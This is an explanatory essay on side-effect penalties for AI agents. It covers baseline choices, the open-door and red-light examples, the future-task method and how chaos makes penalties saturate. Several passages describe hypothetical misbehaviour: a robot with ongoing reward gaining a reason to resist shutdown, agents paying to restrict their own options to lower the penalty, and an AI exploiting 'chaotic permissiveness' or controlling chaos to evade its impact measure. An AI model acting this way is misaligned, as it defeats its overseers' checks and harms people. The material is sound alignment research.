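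Another option is to compare the agent with one that always defers to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which an agent can hand any decision to a human. Kosoy's reference point is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. A penalty with this baseline would compare the driverless car with one that a person drives. The designer would not need to write a safe policy by hand, but the program would have to predict what the person would do. This baseline also assumes that a suitable person is available and can decide quickly enough.

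The paper's own reference value uses a separate set of rules for how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent, rather than treating the agent's absence as one of its actions. Under those rules, people can carry on with their work, so a human driver could keep driving the car. The program would still need a model of what people do when the agent is absent.

All these substitutes need information about the particular task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and is not always possible. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before using such penalties for continuous control tasks. But one safe policy is still easier to write than a list of everything the agent must not damage. For example, if a driving policy can keep the car in its lane and stop, its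 designer doesn't need to write a separate rule for each fence.

The choice of default also determines what counts as harm. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligent decisions. The two drugs illustrate this, assuming that a patient's response to each is independent of their response to the other and of whether they would recover untreated. If the default is no treatment, withholding treatment causes no harm by definition. If the default is the drug that never kills anyone, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30% of patients would die untreated but survive with that drug. Changing the default from no treatment to that drug also raises the other drug's expected harm from 0.1 to 0.16.

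## Whether an agent should undo its own effects

Victoria Krakovna has defended each of the two inaction baselines in turn. She recalled on AXRP that she had concluded the stepwise baseline was clearly better after she and her colleagues found in experiments that it stopped a robot from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. By July 2020 she had changed her mind. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a LessWrong post she wrote as Vika (2020), she argued that an agent should sometimes undo what it has done, and that the stepwise baseline never gives it a reason to.

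Defenders of the stepwise baseline want to remove every incentive for an agent to undo its effects, because it may undo useful ones. Krakovna would rather keep the incentive and protect the useful effects in another way.

### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to go from a house to a shop. It opens the front door to get out. The robot reaches the shop whether or not it closes the door behind it, but if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house and breaks it. Closing the door keeps the vase intact.

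Suppose the deviation measure depends only on the vase. It is 1 if the vase breaks in one world but not the other, and 0 otherwise. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the robot gets a penalty of 1 for opening the door, because the wind would break the vase if the robot then did nothing. It gets this penalty whether or not it later closes the door. By the next step, the baseline includes the open door and a vase that is about to break, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door saves a vase that breaks in the baseline, so a measure that counts every difference adds another penalty of 1.

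With the initial inaction baseline, the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. The robot then receives a penalty of 1 at each step after the vase breaks, and none if it closes the door. The totals for the trip are:

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, counting every difference | 1 | 2 |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | 1 | 1 |
| Initial inaction | 2 | 0 |

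Counting only losses makes the robot indifferent, so it will leave the door open if closing it takes any effort.

Krakovna's post adds a case with higher stakes. A parked car has to drive along a straight road to its destination, and a pedestrian ahead is crossing at a red light. Once the car accelerates, it keeps its speed unless it does something else. It hits the pedestrian in the inaction rollout, so it receives the penalty as soon as it accelerates. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so driving on matches the baseline and adds no penalty, while braking departs from it.

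Suppose arriving earns 10 if the car runs the light and 9 if it stops, and a difference in the pedestrian's fate counts for 3. With β = 1 and the stepwise baseline, running the light scores 7. Stopping scores 3 if the measure counts every difference and 6 if it counts only losses. Raising β doesn't make the car stop at the light, because both routes incur the penalty for accelerating. The car runs the light until β passes about 3.3, and stays parked at higher values. With the initial baseline, where the pedestrian is unhurt, running the light scores at most 7 and stopping scores 9.

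Stuart Armstrong replied that the example shows why a penalty needs information about what things mean, since a car may scare a pigeon off the road but must not kill a pedestrian. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should make that distinction, and that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect. The arithmetic supports her, because a larger penalty for killing the pedestrian would make the car less likely to set off but no more likely to brake.

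Another commenter suggested comparing each option with the present moment, when the pedestrian is still alive. Alexander Turner objected that this would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve far less once switched off than it can now. He suggested replacing the no-op with a simple policy trained to capture what normally happens. If that policy brakes at red lights, running the light counts as the deviation, but such a default is again specific to the task.

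### Giving the penalty back

The stepwise baseline fails in both examples because an agent can't lower its total penalty by preventing a delayed effect it has set in motion. The agent receives a penalty c₁ for setting the effect in motion and a further penalty c₂, which is zero or more, if it later prevents the effect. Its total is c₁ if it lets the harm happen and c₁ + c₂ if it doesn't. Rewarding prevention would require subtracting part of c₁, and a robot that has rescued a vase could then get the same reduction by putting the vase back on the belt.

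Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose a penalty with such a refund. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, the penalty for each step is

**γ · d(next state) − d(current state)**

where d is the distance from the baseline. An action that moves the world away from the baseline costs the agent reward, and one that moves it back earns reward. Added up over T steps, with later steps discounted, the terms cancel until only γᵀ · d(final state) remains. The agent therefore pays only for its final impact. Opening the door and closing it again costs nothing. But with the initial inaction baseline, rescuing the vase and then letting it break costs nothing either.

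### Is the effect part of the task?

Krakovna argues that an agent should undo an effect unless the effect is part of the task's objective. The shopping robot opens the door only to get out, and letting in the wind or a burglar is not part of its task, so it should close the door. The robot at the belt has the task of saving the vase, so it should leave the vase where it is safe.

Lindner and colleagues explain why agents undo the wrong things. A designer usually rewards an event that signals success, such as taking the vase off the belt. The designer wants the task done for its consequences, such as the vase staying whole, but can't reward every consequence separately. The penalty counts these consequences as deviations, so the agent gains by undoing them.

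They suggest separating the two cases with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The agent should not undo the children of the goal state, which are its direct effects in the graph, but it may undo anything else. The broken vase is a child of the open door and not of the robot's arrival at the shop, so the robot may prevent the breakage. On the belt, the vase survives because the robot completed its task, so the robot must not reverse that effect.

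Someone has to supply the graph, and the task needs a definite goal state. Many tasks have none because the agent earns reward gradually, and Lindner and colleagues leave those as an open problem. The rule can also protect the wrong effects. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power plant and should then clean up the resulting pollution. If the goal is a working plant, both the electricity and the pollution follow from it, so the rule would protect both. Krakovna thought that telling them apart might require information about human preferences.

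### The case for returning to the initial baseline

Krakovna proposes keeping the initial baseline, which rewards both kinds of undoing, and relying on the task reward to protect the wanted effects. Designers already have to specify what counts as a completed task, but they can't be expected to list everything that an agent should leave alone.

This means rewarding every state in which the task is still done. In the 20-step example of the vase on the belt, the robot collected a single reward, and putting the vase back cut its penalty from 1.6 to 0.5. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the vase is whole. A robot that moves the vase to safety and leaves it there collects 4 and scores 2.4 after the 1.6 penalty. If the robot puts the vase back, the vase breaks at step 10, so the robot collects 1.8 and scores 1.3 after the 0.5 penalty. A robot that never touches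 the vase scores 1.8.

An agent can also exploit a one-time reward in a cruder way. In Krakovna's first version of the belt world, the robot kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again. She prevented this by making sure the robot could never catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a bit of a hack.

For designers who can't write a reward of this kind, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the idle copy begins from the rewarded state. In the belt example, the new baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting the vase back on the belt counts as a new deviation. The shopping robot earns no reward until it reaches the shop, so its baseline until then is still the house with the door shut.

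Restarting the baseline at each reward requires rewards that are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the shopping robot received one for getting through the door, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the robot would again have no reason to close it. Some effects of earlier actions may also not have happened yet when the baseline restarts, such as damage from wind that comes through the open door after the robot has reached the shop. Krakovna therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task.

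The last part of her proposal allows the penalty to be computed from the current state, either by picking a random state from the idle run as the baseline or by comparing whole plans. To save computation when comparing plans, the program can simulate the agent's plan and inaction for a random number of steps and compare only the resulting states.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding the completed state. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it pursue the rewarded states and ignore their side effects. Tasks without a clear finish have no completed state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. In the belt example, the robot gains 0.1 per step, after subtracting the penalty, while the vase is safe, so it would lose 1.1 in reward if it were switched off after step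 9.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that designers could write such rewards for ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer because patients will live longer and do things with their lives. An agent rewarded for producing the cure might satisfy the wording of its goal and still leave people unable to use the cure. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good consequences is difficult. She also found restarting the baseline "a bit hacky" and said the right choice remained an open problem.

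### Old changes and a limited time window

The incentive to undo also lasts as long as the initial baseline is in use. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose a robot laid a path across a field two years ago, and a family has since built a house beside it. If the robot had done nothing, there would be no path and probably no house. Tearing up the path or demolishing the house would bring the world closer to the baseline.

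As a compromise, Naiff and Goel consider a limited time window. The agent chooses a plan for the next several steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Changes made before the window are present in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by reversing them. A window of one step gives the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the whole task gives the initial one.

With a window of ten steps, the shopping robot can include both opening and closing the door in its plan. The path across the field is safe. But the robot at the belt can still put the vase back if the vase would break within the ten steps, and the penalty doesn't account for a wind that arrives at step 11. Naiff and Goel think that undoing wanted effects may not be too bad over a short period. The window has to be long enough to include the delayed effects that matter, but short enough that nobody has come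 to rely on the changes. For some tasks, no such length may exist. People might start using a new path the next day, while a leak from a badly fitted pipe might take months to rot a floor.

### Paying to limit one's own options

Armstrong also replied to Krakovna that the stepwise penalty makes an agent's plans inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices.

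Suppose a robot's penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, which is worth 1. The robot starts three steps from the button, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. Its real task takes two steps, and each happens to bring it one step nearer the button. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081 for the first step and 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 for the second, a total of 0.171.

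Now suppose that, before it moves, the robot can instantly make itself unable to reach the button until step 4. The button is then worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so this restriction incurs a penalty of 0.073. The next two steps incur no penalty, because the restriction makes the robot wait equally long to use the button whether it moves or stands still. The remaining wait is three steps after the first step and two after the second. The total penalty therefore falls from 0.171 to 0.073.

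At β = 1, the robot would therefore give up almost 0.098 of its task reward for the restriction, even though it never planned to go to the button. Anyone able to impose the restriction could make the robot give up reward in exchange for it, without helping with the robot's task.

The initial baseline has the same fault. Under this baseline, the idle robot stays three steps from the button, so the working robot receives a penalty of 0.081 at the first step and 0.171 at every later step. It could avoid the whole penalty by ensuring it always needed at least three steps to reach the button.

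Both baselines have this problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one. The problem comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility and relative reachability depend on what the agent could do next, so an agent can change its penalty by changing its own options. A measure that depends only on the surroundings, such as the number of broken vases, doesn't create this incentive. A designer could record the restriction as part of the world's state, which would turn the penalty into an ordinary reward and make the agent formally consistent, but the agent would still gain by restricting itself.

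A different inconsistency arises in the front-door example if the designer replaces the inaction rollout with a rollout of the agent's own plan, as Lindner and colleagues recommend. Suppose the measure counts only losses. While the robot is in the house, a plan to leave the door open carries a penalty of 1 and a plan to close it carries none, so the robot plans to close it. Once the robot is outside, the stepwise baseline contains the open door, and neither choice adds a penalty. A robot that makes a new plan at every step will then leave the door open, because closing it takes effort.

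### Future tasks and a baseline policy

The initial baseline is also part of the method that Krakovna and colleagues call the future task approach. They start from the question of why side effects matter, and answer that people may later want the agent to do other things in the same surroundings. In full, their bonus for still being able to do them is:

**β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)**

The sum is over possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of task i. Every task gets the same probability because the designer doesn't know what people will want. D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step.

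As before, nᵢ and n′ᵢ are the number of steps needed to complete task i from the agent's current state and from the baseline state. The program finds the baseline state by running a baseline policy from the start of the episode. This policy defines what the agent does by default, such as taking a no-op at every step.

Suppose one future task is to put flowers in the vase, which takes two steps from inside the house and six from the shop. With γ = 0.99, a robot that closed the door gets 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, for this task, before the weighting by β, D and F. A robot that left the door open gets 0, because the vase is broken. The bonus therefore rewards the robot for undoing a delayed effect.

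Without the baseline policy, the exponent would be nᵢ alone, which would reward interference, as with the diner's lunch.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in the sushi and box worlds, in a room with a vase on the direct path, and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, where boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so it can't finish without doing something irreversible. For each method, they used the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode in the others.

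| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory in the world with three coins. A small neural network that estimated how quickly the agent could reach each goal could handle that world, but it prevented side effects less reliably. When the researchers removed the baseline policy from the network version, interference rose from 0.05 to 0.64, while side effects stayed the same. This is good evidence that the baseline policy prevents interference. No experiment in these worlds tested whether an agent would undo a delayed effect,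 so the case against the stepwise baseline still depends on examples like the door.

The proof that the method avoids interference applies only to deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%.

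Suppose the program simulates the baseline with its own random events, and the time that future tasks take doesn't matter. If the agent does nothing, the vase is whole in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent keeps the person away from the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gains by interfering. If both worlds use the same random events, the vase falls in both or in neither, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes.

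Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest using the same random events in both worlds, such as the same lottery draw, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

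## How small differences grow and what that does to the penalty

Giving both worlds the same random events keeps them alike only if the agent's action doesn't affect those events. A robot that waters the plants also stirs the air. If small disturbances grow, the stirred air eventually changes other things, such as how the balls bounce in a lottery machine. The agent's world and the baseline then diverge, even if both follow the same deterministic laws. After enough time, most of the differences between them are of a kind that any action would have caused, however careful.

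### A map that doubles every difference

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if tiny differences between two starting states grow until the states are no more alike than two picked at random. This is the main feature of chaos, and one of the simplest systems that has it is the doubling map. It moves a point around a circle with a circumference of 1. A number x gives the point's position, and each step doubles it:

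**x → 2x mod 1**

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, so a point at 0.3 moves to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4.

Let x stand for the weather, and suppose a robot's action shifts it by 0.000001. The distance between the history with the action and the history without it at first doubles at every step, reaching about 0.001 after 10 steps and 0.26 after 18. The steady doubling then ends because two points on this circle can't be more than 0.5 apart. The distance is 0.48 at step 19, 0.05 at step 20 and 0.10 at step 21. After that it continues to vary irregularly, with an average of 0.25, which is also the average distance between two points chosen at random.

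A gentler action only postpones this. A push a million times smaller takes 20 more steps, 38 in all, to produce a distance of about 0.27. In the atmosphere the delay may be even shorter, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran physics-based models of the atmosphere in which the tiniest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each further reduction in their size added less delay.

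Some disturbances may be too small to grow at all. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction wipes out such a small motion. They treat this as separate from whether the weather equations are sensitive to their starting values. But an agent that drives lorries or heats buildings disturbs far more air than a butterfly does.

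### A penalty at its ceiling

A paired comparison measures the distance between two histories, one with the action and one without it, and averages that distance over whatever the agent is unsure of. On the doubling map, the result saturates, reaching a level that no longer depends on what the agent did. Once the histories have separated, a push of 0.000001 and a push of 0.1 both produce an average distance of 0.25.

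Let D be this common penalty and u(a) the task reward for action a. Every action except the no-op then scores

**u(a) − βD**

and the no-op scores 0. Since βD is the same for every action, it can't change their order. If the best action earns more than βD, the agent takes that action, which is the one it would have taken with no penalty. If the best action earns less, the agent does nothing. Adjusting β moves the agent from one of these behaviours to the other, with nothing in between.

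The same thing happens on a small scale in the gridworlds, although they are not chaotic. Unreachability was at its maximum whether or not the agent took the sushi, and whichever way it pushed the box, so the agent behaved much as it did in Krakovna and colleagues' tests without a penalty.

A more realistic measure would combine chaotic variables with stable ones. Suppose it averages the differences in 1,000 variables. One variable records whether a vase is intact, and it differs by 0.5 if the vase breaks. The other 999 follow doubling maps that any movement disturbs, so each differs by 0.25 on average. Walking around the vase then gives a deviation of 0.24975, and walking through it gives 0.25025. If the straight route earns 10 and the detour earns 9, the robot prefers the detour only when β exceeds 2,000. But it stops moving altogether once β passes about 40, and below that it breaks the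 vase. In this example, a β that makes the robot take the detour exists only if fewer than 18 of the variables are chaotic.

The distance levels off at a value set by the ordinary variability of the world, but an agent can still exceed that value. If the agent held the point exactly opposite the baseline at every step, the distance would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. An unprecedented disaster could therefore still increase the penalty, but the agent already incurs a large penalty for crossing the room.

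Lindner and colleagues argue that in environments highly sensitive to an agent's actions, both inaction baselines give the agent an incentive to do nothing unless the penalty is weak. If the designer weakens the penalty enough for the agent to act, the agent may cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish that damage from chaotic change. They add that the severity of the problem depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. Sensitivity to movement stops the agent from doing almost any job, but sensitivity to firing a weapon is harmless because few tasks require it.

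Arbital calls the opposite failure chaotic permissiveness. If every action will change the weather anyway, the AI can choose the changes that suit it, such as causing a hurricane in a chosen place or destroying a target with lightning, and the penalty is no higher than for any other weather. With the initial inaction baseline, this freedom begins after the first move, because the robot's first step permanently separates the two worlds. From then on, the average distance stays at 0.25 even if the robot stands still.

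A powerful enough agent could also control the chaos. One step after the push of 0.000001, the two histories are 0.000002 apart, and a nudge of that size in the other direction brings them back together. After 10 steps, the correction has to be about 0.001. An agent that could track both histories exactly would therefore reduce its penalty by making small corrections early and often. In Arbital's examples, AIs intervene on an enormous scale to reduce their measured impact: one sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather, and another spreads across galaxies to hold everything close to its expected course.

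### Paralysis in ethics

Moral philosophy has a similar argument about people instead of AI. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) start with someone who drives to the supermarket and so slightly speeds or slows many other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who causes some road accidents, prevents others, and affects further conceptions.

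Many moral views hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that doing equal good elsewhere doesn't make up for it. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. On such views, nobody should roll the dice. Yet almost everything people do resembles rolling them, so these views seem to require doing as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the premises.

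Suppose that over the centuries a drive to buy groceries leads to a thousand early deaths and prevents a thousand others, and that a death caused counts one and a half times as much as a death prevented. The net harm is then equivalent to 500 lives lost, which far outweighs the benefit of the groceries. A side-effect measure that counts only losses is similar, because equal gains don't cancel the losses. In a world that has drifted away from the baseline, roughly half of the tracked values will be lower and half higher, and the measure adds up only the decreases. The total is about half of what it would be if every difference counted, so every action still gets a large penalty.

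MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring in their debate. They point out that sensitive dependence also occurs outside chaotic systems, and that chaotic systems can keep their large-scale order when something disturbs the details. Their argument relies only on the sensitivity of traffic and human reproduction to small changes. A designer could therefore leave the weather out of the measure and still find that the two worlds soon contain different people.

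Their preferred solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the distant future, so that actions with large enough expected benefits can outweigh the unforeseeable harm. For an AI, the equivalent would be a task reward larger than βD, at which point a saturated penalty no longer affects which action the AI takes.

### Estimating first and subtracting afterwards

A forecast comparison measures the distance between two probability distributions over the future, one given the action and one given inaction. Armstrong pointed out in 2012 that an AI should estimate the probability of an outcome with and without the action before subtracting one from the other. If it estimates the difference between the two worlds directly, chaos makes the answer large. For example, an AI that expects its action to move a hurricane can predict that the two worlds will differ greatly, even if it can't predict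 where the hurricane will go.

Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to strike any of ten stretches of coast, whether or not the AI acts, and that any action reshuffles the result. For each stretch the probability is 0.1 in both forecasts, so the forecast comparison gives 0. In a pair of actual histories, the hurricane strikes different stretches nine times out of ten, so the paired comparison gives 0.9. In general, for any quantity f that takes the values f₁ and f₀ in the two worlds,

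**|E(f₁) − E(f₀)| ≤ E|f₁ − f₀|**

where E is the average. Subtracting averages lets chance differences in opposite directions cancel, and averaging the distances does not.

For the doubling map, the difference between forecasts can be calculated exactly. Suppose the agent knows the starting point only to within 0.001, so its forecast spreads evenly over an interval of that length. The action shifts the interval by 0.000001. The two intervals overlap except for a thousandth of their length at each end, so the total variation distance between the forecasts is 0.001. Doubling stretches the intervals and the shift between them equally, so the distance stays the same at first. By step 10 each forecast covers the whole circle, and further steps spread both more evenly.

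If the agent instead knows the starting point to within 0.000000001, the push is a thousand times the length of the interval, so the two forecasts don't overlap.

| Step | Distance between the two histories | Forecasts, start known to 0.001 | Forecasts, start known to 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.26 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 1 |
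| 28 | 0.44 | 0.000002 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.26 | under 0.000001 | 0.07 |

The vague forecaster's penalty never exceeds 0.001, while the precise forecaster's stays at its maximum of 1 through step 28. The two forecasters differ only in their knowledge, since the action and the world are the same for both. An agent with perfect knowledge would have a penalty of 1 from step 0 onward, even though the two worlds are only a millionth apart at step 0.

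Sorting positions into ten equal cells helps in the early steps, because two nearby points usually fall into the same cell. It doesn't help a perfect forecaster much after step 18, when the two points are usually in different cells. Lindner and colleagues likewise object that coarse-graining leaves the environment as sensitive as before, and that small differences can change even coarse features such as the day's weather. They also warn that an advanced AI may find it useful to change how it represents the world, in which case the designer would no longer choose the features.

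### The voter's breakfast

Armstrong and Levinstein prefer forecasts because of cases like a breakfast that swings an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because the AI served apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't want it to count as high impact, because so many other small things could have swung such a close election.

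Suppose apricots raise the chance that this voter chooses Alice from 50% to 70%, and a single vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result. Serving apricots then raises the forecast of an Alice victory by 0.0002. If the vote did decide the result, a paired comparison of the two histories would record a different winner. But if the AI knew how everyone else would vote and how this voter would respond to each breakfast, its forecast would change from a Bob victory to an Alice victory. The penalty would then be large, as it should be, because the AI would be choosing the winner.

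The philosopher Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains how an event can depend on an earlier one in one sense and be independent of it in another. In a chaotic system, individual histories that start close together move apart, while forecasts that start far apart come together. Park writes the second fact as

**P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B)**

as t grows. Learning that a butterfly flapped its wings long ago therefore leaves the chance of a tornado where it was. Yet if a tornado did strike a particular place, it very probably wouldn't have struck there had the butterfly kept still. Changing the past re-rolls the dice, and a tornado at any given place and time is a rare result.

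Park compares the butterfly with a man in London who sneezes just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but for a different reason. The tornado would have touched down no matter whether or how he sneezed. A forecast comparison gives both cases a penalty near zero, while a paired comparison gives the butterfly a large penalty and the sneeze almost none.

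Park thinks there is no correct answer to whether the butterfly "causes" the tornado, because the ordinary idea of a cause combines two conditions that usually hold together: the effect would have been different without the cause, and the cause changes the effect's probability. Park adds that people value causal knowledge because it lets them steer events, which nobody can do with butterflies. This supports using forecasts in a penalty meant to stop an AI from steering the world, but less so if the AI can measure and predict much better than people can.

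*Does butterfly affect?* also recommends comparing whole ranges of possible worlds. A commenter on the essay compares chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and asking whether the total is odd. Changing any one number from odd to even flips the answer. The chance of an odd total stays at 50% for someone who doesn't know the other numbers, but it goes from 0 to 100% or from 100% to 0 for someone who knows them all. Another commenter says more generally that noise reflects the forecaster's ignorance and is not a property of the world.

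Arbital describes a related worry that an AI penalised only for foreseeable effects might be able to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill exactly one of a thousand people. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.001, but the chance that somebody dies rises from 0 to 1. A forecast comparison detects the poison if it includes the number of deaths, but barely detects it if it compares each person's chance of dying separately.

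One reply to the paralysis argument also relies on forecasts. Driving to the supermarket is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, so perhaps everyone could accept it. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply by imagining a community that buys an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves a greater number of patients on board. The purchase lowers everyone's risk of death, but they think it is still wrong. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a version of the reply, arguing that if an action, judged in advance, raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

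The ambulance example shows that a side-effect penalty depends on when the forecast is made. When the community buys the ambulance, nobody knows who will be in its way. Just before the collision, the AI can identify that person, and a forecast made then would show a large change in their chance of survival. The stepwise baseline would detect the collision because it makes a new forecast before every action, while a single forecast made at the time of purchase could miss it.

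### How much an agent could foresee

Research on weather forecasting gives some idea of how much longer an agent's knowledge could keep penalties high. Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86% across 732 starting times in 2020. For a smaller set, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

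Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so no agent could yet use the method to predict the future. Some of the adjustments probably also corrected GraphCast's own errors, since the same starting data reduced another model's errors by at most 21%. Still, the results suggest that the two-week limit partly reflects what forecasters know about the present. An agent with better instruments might foresee effects that are now unpredictable, and so have to count them in the penalty.

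How fast small differences grow in an agent's predictions depends on its model of the world as well as its data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances, and traced this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. In a simplified atmosphere, differences grew about eight times more slowly in a model trained only on the large-scale variables than in the true system. They also compared versions of another weather model, Pangu-Weather. Small disturbances grew slowly in the version that advances 24 hours at a time, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Disturbances grew quickly in the version that advances one hour at a time, which gave useful forecasts for only 2 days.

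Two agents that learned from different data could therefore calculate very different penalties for the same action in the same world. If differences on the doubling map grew eight times more slowly, the two histories would take about 144 steps to separate instead of 18. A paired penalty might work well when a designer tests it with a model in which differences grow more slowly, then saturate after an upgrade to a more detailed model.

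Estimating the forecasts by sampling adds its own error, because two sets of samples from the same distribution always differ a little. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), whose side-effect score compares distributions, this difference is about 0.1 with 1,000 samples.

### How far ahead the rollout looks

Without a rollout, chaos has little effect on the penalty under the stepwise baseline, because the baseline compares the two worlds one step after the action, when a push of 0.000001 has grown to at most 0.000002. The inaction rollout that detects the falling vase also includes later steps, when the states of the two worlds are unrelated.

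The rollout gives step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so the share of the weight from step 18 onwards is γ¹⁸. That is about 83% at γ = 0.99 and about 2% at γ = 0.8. If the measure is the distance between the two points on the circle, the penalty for a single action is roughly:

| Size of the push | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.17 | 0.00007 |

At γ = 0.99, making the push a million times gentler reduces the penalty by less than a fifth, so the agent gains little by being careful. At γ = 0.8, the same change reduces the penalty by a factor of over 80. But the lower discount factor also reduces the weight on real delayed harm, so lasting damage that starts at step 18 counts for only about 2% of its full value.

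With the stepwise baseline, a saturated rollout also adds a new penalty for each action. Suppose a robot's route through a vase takes three moves and the detour around it takes five. At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the chaotic part of the penalty is about 0.63 for the route through the vase and 1.05 for the detour. This difference of about 0.42 gives the robot an extra reason to break the vase, unless the penalty for breaking it is larger.

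A designer could stop the rollout before the worlds diverge. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead in their gridworlds, and after nine steps on the doubling map the push has grown only to about 0.0005. How long a rollout can be depends on the system. Park puts the timescale of chaos at about 14 days for the weather and 5 seconds for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). A robot that tidies a kitchen can finish long before it changes the weather, but a chemical plant whose waste takes years to poison a river needs a rollout of years, and the weather will diverge long before then.

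### What the agent can still do

Attainable utility and relative reachability compare what the agent could achieve in the two worlds, which can be the same even when the worlds look very different. If it rains in only one of them, a robot indoors can still reach its charger in both.

Chaos can even make the agent's options more equal across histories. Suppose an agent on the doubling map knows its position exactly and can nudge the point by up to 0.000001 at each step. The map magnifies a nudge about a million times in 20 steps, so the agent can get from any point on the circle to any other within that time. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of every point is then between 0.82 and 1, so relative reachability can't exceed 0.18, even if the two histories lead to opposite sides of the circle.

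The order of averaging and subtracting matters here too. For relative reachability and attainable utility, Krakovna and colleagues average each world's values along its rollout and then subtract. For unreachability, they compare the two rollouts state by state. Suppose an auxiliary goal is attainable only in fair weather, so its value V is 1 in one half of the circle and 0 in the other. A state-by-state comparison of V gives about 0.42 at γ = 0.99. Averaging each world's values first gives a typical difference of only about 0.04, because both worlds have fair weather about half the time.

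This protection depends on how the designer defines states and goals. If a state includes the exact weather, which the agent can't control, then once the actual world has diverged from the baseline, the agent may be unable to reach any of the states it could have reached from the baseline. Relative reachability then counts all of them as lost, whatever the agent did. Random reward functions that assign a value to every detailed state also depend on the weather, although averaging over a long rollout would reduce the effect.

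Small differences can also affect the agent's abilities directly. In only one of the two worlds, a storm might cut the power to the charger, or an operator who slept badly might switch the robot off. The values then differ greatly for reasons unrelated to whether the agent was careful.

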